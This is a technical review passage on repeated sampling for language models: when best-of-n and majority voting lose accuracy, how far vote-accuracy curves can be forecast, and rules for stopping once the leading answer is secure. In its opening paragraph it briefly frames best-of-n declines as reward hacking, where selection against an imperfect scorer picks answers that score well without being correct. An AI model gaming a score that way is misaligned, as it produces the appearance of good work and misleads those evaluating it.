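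Best-of-n accuracy can fall as samples are added only if scores have more than two levels and some wrong answers are among the highest scored. Suppose 30% of samples are correct and score 0.9, 69% are wrong and score 0.5, and 1% are wrong but score 0.95. Best-of-n then picks a correct answer if the candidates include at least one correct answer and none of the overrated ones, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ. That is 30% for one sample, 88% for ten and 37% for a hundred. The scorer ranks nearly every pair of answers correctly, but a hundred candidates will usually include at least one that it overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this rise and fall as common and treats it as reward hacking, in which a method that maximises an imperfect score finds answers that score well without being good.

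Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, prove that neither voting nor best-of-n is guaranteed to improve with more samples. Their standard is that an accurate enough scorer should make a method's shortfall from the best possible answer as small as desired, and keep it there at every larger sample count. Voting fails this standard on a question with several wrong answers that are each more common than the correct one, where more samples don't help even if a perfectly accurate scorer weights the votes. Best-of-n fails it on a question where the shortfall grows at least in proportion to the square root of n until it reaches a fixed level. Both questions are constructed worst cases, so the theorems don't show how often a decline happens.

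One experiment sampled between 100 and 2,000 answers per problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME 2024 and selected answers with AceMath-7B-RM, a scorer trained on mathematics. Best-of-n accuracy tended to fall as the sample count grew, while voting accuracy stayed low and improved little. On MATH-500 with 500 samples, best-of-n scored 83.6% and a plain vote 86.4%.

Di and colleagues' method discards answers that appear too rarely, then picks the highest-scoring answer that remains. With a cutoff of 1.5% of the samples, it reached 87.4% on MATH-500. On AIME, its performance did not decline significantly as samples were added. This supports the explanation that extra samples hurt by adding rare, overrated answers, since the method removes them.

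*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) reports another decline, in tests with one to 512 candidates. Accuracy levelled off and then fell with two ordinary scorers, one trained to judge outcomes and the other to judge individual steps. The paper attributes the fall to scorers mistaking correct answers for wrong ones, but some wrong answers must also have scored too high. If a scorer sometimes rejected correct answers but never accepted wrong ones, accuracy would keep improving with more candidates.

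### Evidence from reasoning models

Bahuguna tried to repeat the GPQA Diamond study with three reasoning models but could not get enough complete answers from paid online services on a small budget. Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 models with and without step-by-step reasoning provides some of the missing evidence.

Reasoning made the errors more alike. On GPQA Diamond, two wrong answers from the 8B model to the same question matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without it. This ought to make voting less effective, but reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average over five benchmarks and two model sizes. A shared wrong answer can win the vote only on such questions. Their share fell least for the 8B model on GPQA Diamond, by a factor of 1.4.

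Voting still helped on balance. On the benchmarks other than MATH-500, going from one sample to eight cut errors by 16% for the reasoning models that Althoubi tested and by 9% for the others.

Komiyama and colleagues' results agree. The estimated limit of voting accuracy was above single-sample accuracy in all 24 combinations of their six reasoning models and four benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the most common answer was wrong on 27% to 37% of questions, compared with well over 60% for Bahuguna's two models, so voting can reduce accuracy on far fewer questions.

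Extra samples can change accuracy only slightly on easier benchmarks. Loo tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with up to 20 samples on 250 questions. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, accuracy fluctuated and ended 0.4 points higher, a difference of one question. On MATH-500, accuracy rose until about ten samples and declined slightly beyond 15.

Loo suggests that extra samples introduce occasional errors on problems the model already solves. With a plain vote, extra samples wouldn't do this on problems the model usually gets right. But Loo had a second model choose the answer, and that model may well have become less reliable as the number of responses grew.

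More recent models also make consistent errors. Bahuguna cites a test of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, in which 60% of the errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 when researchers reworded the question. If repeated samples are equally consistent, voting will not correct these errors, but it will not lower accuracy much either. A model that gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time is right at most 20% of the time with a single sample, so voting can lower its expected accuracy on that question by at most 20 points.

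### A contest with a time limit

The third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO 3), held in 2026, gave programs five hours on a single graphics processor to solve 50 olympiad-level problems. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, entered the open model GPT-OSS-120B with a weighted vote over eight attempts at each problem. The best score was 42 out of 50. The organisers separately estimated that 20 attempts by the same model would include a correct answer for about 45.5 of the problems, with a 95% interval from 43 to 48.

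Nitarach attributes the difference to voting, which discards some correct answers. The score of 42 is the best of 21 runs, which averaged 39.3, so the typical gap is about six problems rather than three and a half. But the coverage figure is based on 20 attempts and the vote used only eight, so for some of those problems the correct answer may never have appeared among the eight. The gap overstates how many correct answers the vote discarded.

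In the same contest, the score of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B fell sharply, from an average of 31.0 over three runs with eight attempts per problem to 26 with 32 attempts. The time limit was the likely cause. More attempts left less time for each one, and the accuracy of a single attempt dropped from 61% to 52%. This is a drawback of sampling more on fixed hardware, but it differs from the declines above, which occur even when every sample is as good as before.

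Nitarach also concludes that the models' wrong answers scatter widely, because every estimate of the correlation between attempts at the same problem was negative. These estimates are not evidence of how the errors were spread, because the formula gives a negative value for any problem with both right and wrong attempts. For such problems it reduces to −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of attempts, so it gives −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, regardless of the model.

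### How large the falls have been

The table lists the falls in average accuracy for which researchers have published figures that are directly comparable, including two from earlier sections.

| Model and benchmark | Comparison | Change | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 151 questions from GPQA Diamond | 1 to 64 votes | −0.03 points | Far too small to distinguish from zero |
| Llama-70B, HumanEval | 64 to 256 samples | −1.5 | Groups similar programs; still above one sample |
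| Compressed Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH-500 | Greedy answer to 5 votes | −3.0 | 22 changed answers; greedy baseline |
| Claude Opus 4.5, GSM8K | 1 to 5 votes | −3.7 | Length limit may have cut answers short |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIMO 3 | 8 to 32 attempts | −10 | Less time per attempt; one run with 32 |

All of these falls are smaller than four points, except the one on the contest with a time limit, and each could have a cause other than a wrong answer becoming more likely to win as votes are added. Chen and colleagues' curves for GPT-3.5 are still the clearest examples of that effect on a whole benchmark.

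However, these benchmarks are too small to rule out a loss of one or two points from voting, though they can rule out a large one. If the change has a standard deviation of 30 points between questions, the average change has a standard error of about two points on GPQA Diamond and more than five on a 30-problem contest.

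## How far beyond the measured sample count can a forecast be trusted?

A pool of 64 stored answers per question is enough to estimate the result of a vote over any number of answers up to 64. A vote over 1,000 answers needs a forecast, which becomes riskier the further it extends beyond the measured count.

### What a few samples per question can determine

Suppose a researcher draws J samples per question on a task with two possible answers and marks each sample right or wrong. Liu proves that, with enough questions, these marks determine the benchmark's accuracy for every vote of up to J samples. They generally don't determine it for larger votes without further assumptions, however many questions the researcher adds, so accuracy for those votes has to be forecast.

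J samples per question are enough to hold a vote of J, but the counts of right answers don't determine the accuracy of a larger vote. If a model answers a question correctly with probability q, the chance of any particular number of right answers among J samples is a polynomial in q of degree at most J. Over a whole benchmark, the counts therefore fix only the averages of q, q², q³ and so on up to qᴶ. The accuracy of a larger vote also depends on higher powers.

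Benchmarks with different mixes of question difficulty can have the same expected results at three samples per question, as two invented examples show. On benchmark A, the model's success probability, q, is 35% on one-eighth of the questions, 55% on three-quarters and 75% on the remaining eighth. On benchmark B, q is 45% on half the questions and 65% on the other half. The averages of q, q² and q³ are the same for both, so on both benchmarks the model is expected to get all three samples right on 18.3% of questions, two on 38.9%, one on 32.4% and none on 10.5%.

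| Votes | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| 5 | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| 25 | 65% | 62% |
| 101 | 76% | 58% |
| No limit | 87.5% | 50.0% |

Accuracy on A keeps rising, while accuracy on B peaks at 27 votes and then falls below its starting point. A fourth sample per question would in principle distinguish the two, but the counts would differ so little that detecting the difference would take more than 100,000 questions.

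A simpler pair of benchmarks shows why accuracy at large sample counts is hard to predict. Suppose a model's success probability is 51% on every question of one benchmark and 49% on every question of another. With eleven votes, accuracy is about 53% on the first and 47% on the second. With 101 votes, it is about 58% and 42%, and with unlimited votes, 100% and 0%. Liu shows that the two probabilities can be arbitrarily close to one half, so two curves can be almost identical at every measured sample count and still end 100 percentage points apart.

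With 11 samples on each of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the estimate of single-sample accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. That is too large to separate 51% from 49% reliably.

### Short forecasts and long ones

Forecasts are safer when they stay closer to the measured sample count. A benchmark's accuracy is an average over its questions, so it can't change by more than the accuracy on the question that changes most. On a two-answer task, going from 9 votes to 11 can therefore move accuracy by at most 2.3 points, whatever the mix of questions. Doubling the number of votes can move it by at most about eight points, and a tenfold increase can move it by at most about 25. Real curves usually move much less than these limits.

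The measured part of the curve also has errors, which Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) study for best-of-n in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*. Someone who picks the best sample count from a curve is comparing all of them, so the margin of error has to hold for the whole curve at once. With a standard design, it takes 192,000 answers, or 1,920 per question, to estimate a curve covering 64 sample counts on a 100-question benchmark to within about three points at 95% confidence.

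Sarkar and Baichoo argue that much of this effort is avoidable. At 64 samples, about three-quarters of the variance in whether the chosen answer is correct comes from differences between questions. A benchmark is a fixed list, so a design that returns to every question on it eliminates that source of variance from its estimates.

### Assumptions that make a long forecast possible

One useful assumption is that few questions have a success probability close to one half. Liu proves that if none lies within a distance δ of one half, accuracy on a two-answer task after M votes differs from its limit by at most

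e^(−2Mδ²).

If every question's success probability is at least ten percentage points from one half, accuracy is within 13 points of its limit after 101 votes and within two points after 201. If success probabilities are instead spread smoothly across one half, the guaranteed distance from the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. Questions that balance exactly on either side of one half don't slow convergence, because gains on those above it cancel losses on those below.

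Feng and colleagues get the same square-root rate for votes with more than two answers by assuming that the probabilities of the two leading answers are spread evenly over their possible values. In their experiments, the vote's errors followed a power law closely on questions where the most common answer was correct, and less closely on the others.

Checking the assumption takes about as many samples as the forecast was meant to avoid. Estimating one question's success probability to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 samples. Stored answers from an older model might show how many questions have a success probability near one half, but some of those questions will probably be on the other side of one half for a new model.

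The other way to restore a forecast is to assume a family of difficulty distributions and use a few samples to choose one member. For benchmarks A and B, the Beta distribution that matches the averages of q and q² gives a limit of about 69% for the vote, which is 18 points too low for A and 19 too high for B. The fit doesn't reveal these errors, because the counts from three samples are the same for both benchmarks. Real benchmarks may well be smoother than these two, and Liu's fitted forecasts were accurate for three and five votes, but that result is weak evidence that they would be accurate for a hundred.

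When a question has more than two possible answers, recording only whether each sampled answer is right isn't enough to calculate the accuracy of even a three-answer plurality vote, because that also depends on how often two wrong answers match. If the researcher stores J answers per question, those answers can be used to estimate the accuracy of plurality votes over up to J answers. Forecasting larger votes requires the probability of each possible answer to each question, which means three numbers per question on GPQA Diamond and up to 999 on AIME.

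A fitted family would therefore have to describe how errors are distributed over the wrong options as well as how hard the questions are, unless that distribution is even, which it clearly isn't on GPQA Diamond.

### Does a curve carry over to another benchmark or model?

A researcher could also forecast from a vote-accuracy curve fitted in another setting. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this, but Komiyama and colleagues' results for six reasoning models allow a rough one. Using each model's gain on AIME 2024 to forecast its gain on AIME 2025 gives an average error of 2.3 points, which is less than one question. Using its gain on AIME 2025 to forecast its gain on GPQA Diamond gives an average error of 7.4 points, and the forecast is too high for all six models. So a gain may carry over from one year's contest to the next, but not from a mathematics contest to a multiple-choice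 science test.

Komiyama and colleagues tested a related kind of transfer. They combined the answers of three models in a weighted vote, chose the weights using AIME 2024, and applied them to AIME 2025. The vote did at least as well as the best of its three models in 106 of 165 combinations, and worse in the other 59.

Using one model's curve to forecast another model's gains looks riskier. In *Certified Self-Consistency*, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) trained two models further on the MATH-500 problems. The training rewarded a clear lead for the most common answer, without using the correct answers. The gain from voting, before and after this training, is the difference between each model's single-sample score and its 100-sample vote score.

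| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.1 → 62.2 (+15.1) | 84.5 → 85.6 (+1.1) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.4 → 36.6 (+5.2) | 72.0 → 81.2 (+9.2) |

The same training on the same problems nearly eliminated the gain from sampling more answers for the larger model and almost doubled it for the smaller one, so a curve from before the training would have been badly wrong for both.

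Changing the temperature or prompt wording can matter as much as changing the model, as in Liu's experiments. The general shape of the curve may be more stable than the size of the gain. Feng and colleagues found that free-response curves were regular and multiple-choice curves were irregular across temperatures from 0.4 to 1.

There is better evidence on coverage. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They kept the total number of tokens fixed and compared one long attempt at each task with ten shorter ones, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. The table also shows what the models gained when the researchers raised the token limit for a single attempt far above its usual level.

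| Benchmark | Ten short attempts instead of one long one | Higher token limit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | +28.3 points | +0.3 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +18.9 | +11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | +2.8 | +11.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +2.8 | +0.3 |

The best way to use extra computation therefore depends on the benchmark. Separate attempts work better on HealthBench and longer attempts work better on FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. The gain from ten attempts also tended to be smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks, so a forecast based on the older models' curves would have been too high for the newer ones. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten attempts than with one, presumably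 because each attempt had only a tenth of the tokens.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from school testing to this problem. The method uses earlier models' answers to estimate each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Each model gets a single ability score. An S-shaped curve converts the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability of success, which is then used to calculate coverage at any sample count. A new model needs to answer only enough questions to estimate its ability, and that estimate can then be used for other benchmarks that measure the same ability.

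Truong and colleagues call their evidence on repeated sampling preliminary. It comes from 12 models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 samples per question. A single ability score implies that two models with the same average on a benchmark have the same success probability on every question. GPT-OSS-20B and MetaStone-S1-32B started with nearly equal scores on AIME 2025 but gained very different amounts from voting, which is a reason to doubt that one number per model is enough to forecast the results of voting.

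AISI's *More compute, more capability* lists as an open question how to estimate performance at large token budgets from runs with smaller budgets, and AISI is developing methods for this. One obstacle appeared in its cybersecurity tests, where the models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use at least ten million tokens. Runs with smaller budgets therefore had no successes on those tasks to extrapolate from.

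### Stopping when the leading answer is secure

A program that only has to answer questions, without planning a sampling budget in advance, doesn't need a forecast. It can sample answers to each question until the leading answer is statistically secure, then move on to the next. Easy questions take only a few samples, which leaves more samples for questions where the top answers are nearly tied.

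Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's Martingale Majority Certificate is one such rule. It keeps two running scores for each question, both starting at 1. A simple version, with a 10% limit on the chance of certifying the wrong leader, works like this:

1. Note which answer is leading and which is second, then draw a new sample.
2. Update the first score, which compares the leader with the runner-up. Multiply it by 1.5 if the new sample matches the leader and by 0.5 if it matches the runner-up. Otherwise leave it alone.
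3. Update the second score, which compares the leader with all the remaining answers together. Multiply it by 1.5 if the new sample matches the leader and by 0.5 if it matches neither of the top two. Leave it alone if it matches the runner-up.
4. Stop and return the leader once both scores have reached 10. If the sample limit comes first, return the leader without a certificate.

If the leader is really no more common than the runner-up, then on average it wins at most half of the votes between them and the first score doesn't grow. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10. This bound holds however often the program checks, whereas repeating an ordinary significance test after every sample would give many false alarms. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also let the multipliers adapt to the votes so far, which speeds up the rule.

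Strictly, their proof covers a leader that is never truly ahead at any step. It doesn't directly cover a contest in which the leader changes and the score carries over to the new leader.

If every sample agrees, this version stops after seven, because the first sets the leader and six more raise both scores to 11.4. For closer contests, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate the number of samples as

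2(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two answers and ε is the permitted chance of error. At 10%, that is about ten samples when the probabilities are 70% and 10%, but over 300 when they are 40% and 30%.

The second score can keep the rule from stopping early on free-response questions. Suppose the leader has 30% of the probability, the runner-up has 10%, and the other 60% is scattered over answers that rarely repeat. The leader is three times as common as the runner-up, but the scattered answers together outnumber it, so the second score tends to shrink and the program usually runs to its limit. A fuller version of the rule tests several runners-up separately, which leaves fewer answers in the remainder.

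Feng and colleagues' method, Blend-ASC, divides a fixed number of samples among all the questions. It gives each new sample to a question whose leading answer still looks uncertain. At first it judges this mainly by a simple estimate of the chance that the second-place answer is actually more probable, and later by a stricter measure that works better with many samples. Komiyama and colleagues' rule estimates the odds that the leading answer is the model's most probable answer, allowing for answers that haven't appeared yet, and stops sampling when the odds are high enough.

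| Rule and test | Fixed vote | Average samples under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Martingale certificate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 100 | 75 |
| The same, after the extra training | 100 | 67 |
| Blend-ASC, six combinations of model and benchmark, temperature 0.8 | 64 | 12 |
| The same, temperature 1.0 | 64 | 21 |
| Komiyama and colleagues' rule, GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500 | 10 | 3 |
| The same | 100 | about 10 |

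In each case accuracy was about the same as with the fixed vote. The rows don't compare the rules fairly, because the models differ and only the first rule is designed to give a strict guarantee. Feng and colleagues report that Blend-ASC needs 6.8 times fewer samples at a temperature of 0.8, but that figure is the average of six separate ratios. The ratio of total samples is 5.3, or 3.1 at a temperature of 1.0. They also counted only questions whose modal answer was correct, so the savings on a whole benchmark could be different. Komiyama and colleagues found that their rule saved a smaller proportion of tokens than of samples, because it stops early mostly on easy questions, where responses tend to be short.

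All three rules certify that an answer is the model's most common one, which doesn't make it correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the martingale rule stops after seven samples and certifies that answer.

A secure leader is wrong more often in some subjects than in others. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) took a vote over eight samples from each of three reasoning models and measured how many of the eight agreed with the winner. When they paired a question the vote got right with one it got wrong, agreement was higher on the right one in 90% of pairs on AIME, 75% on GPQA Diamond and 67% on law questions. Chance would give 50%. The weaker result on GPQA Diamond fits the failure of the agreement gate there.

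On GPQA Diamond, combining the model's stated confidence with agreement ranked 80% of pairs correctly with two samples, more than agreement alone did with eight. Even with eight samples, the combination ranked only 82% correctly.
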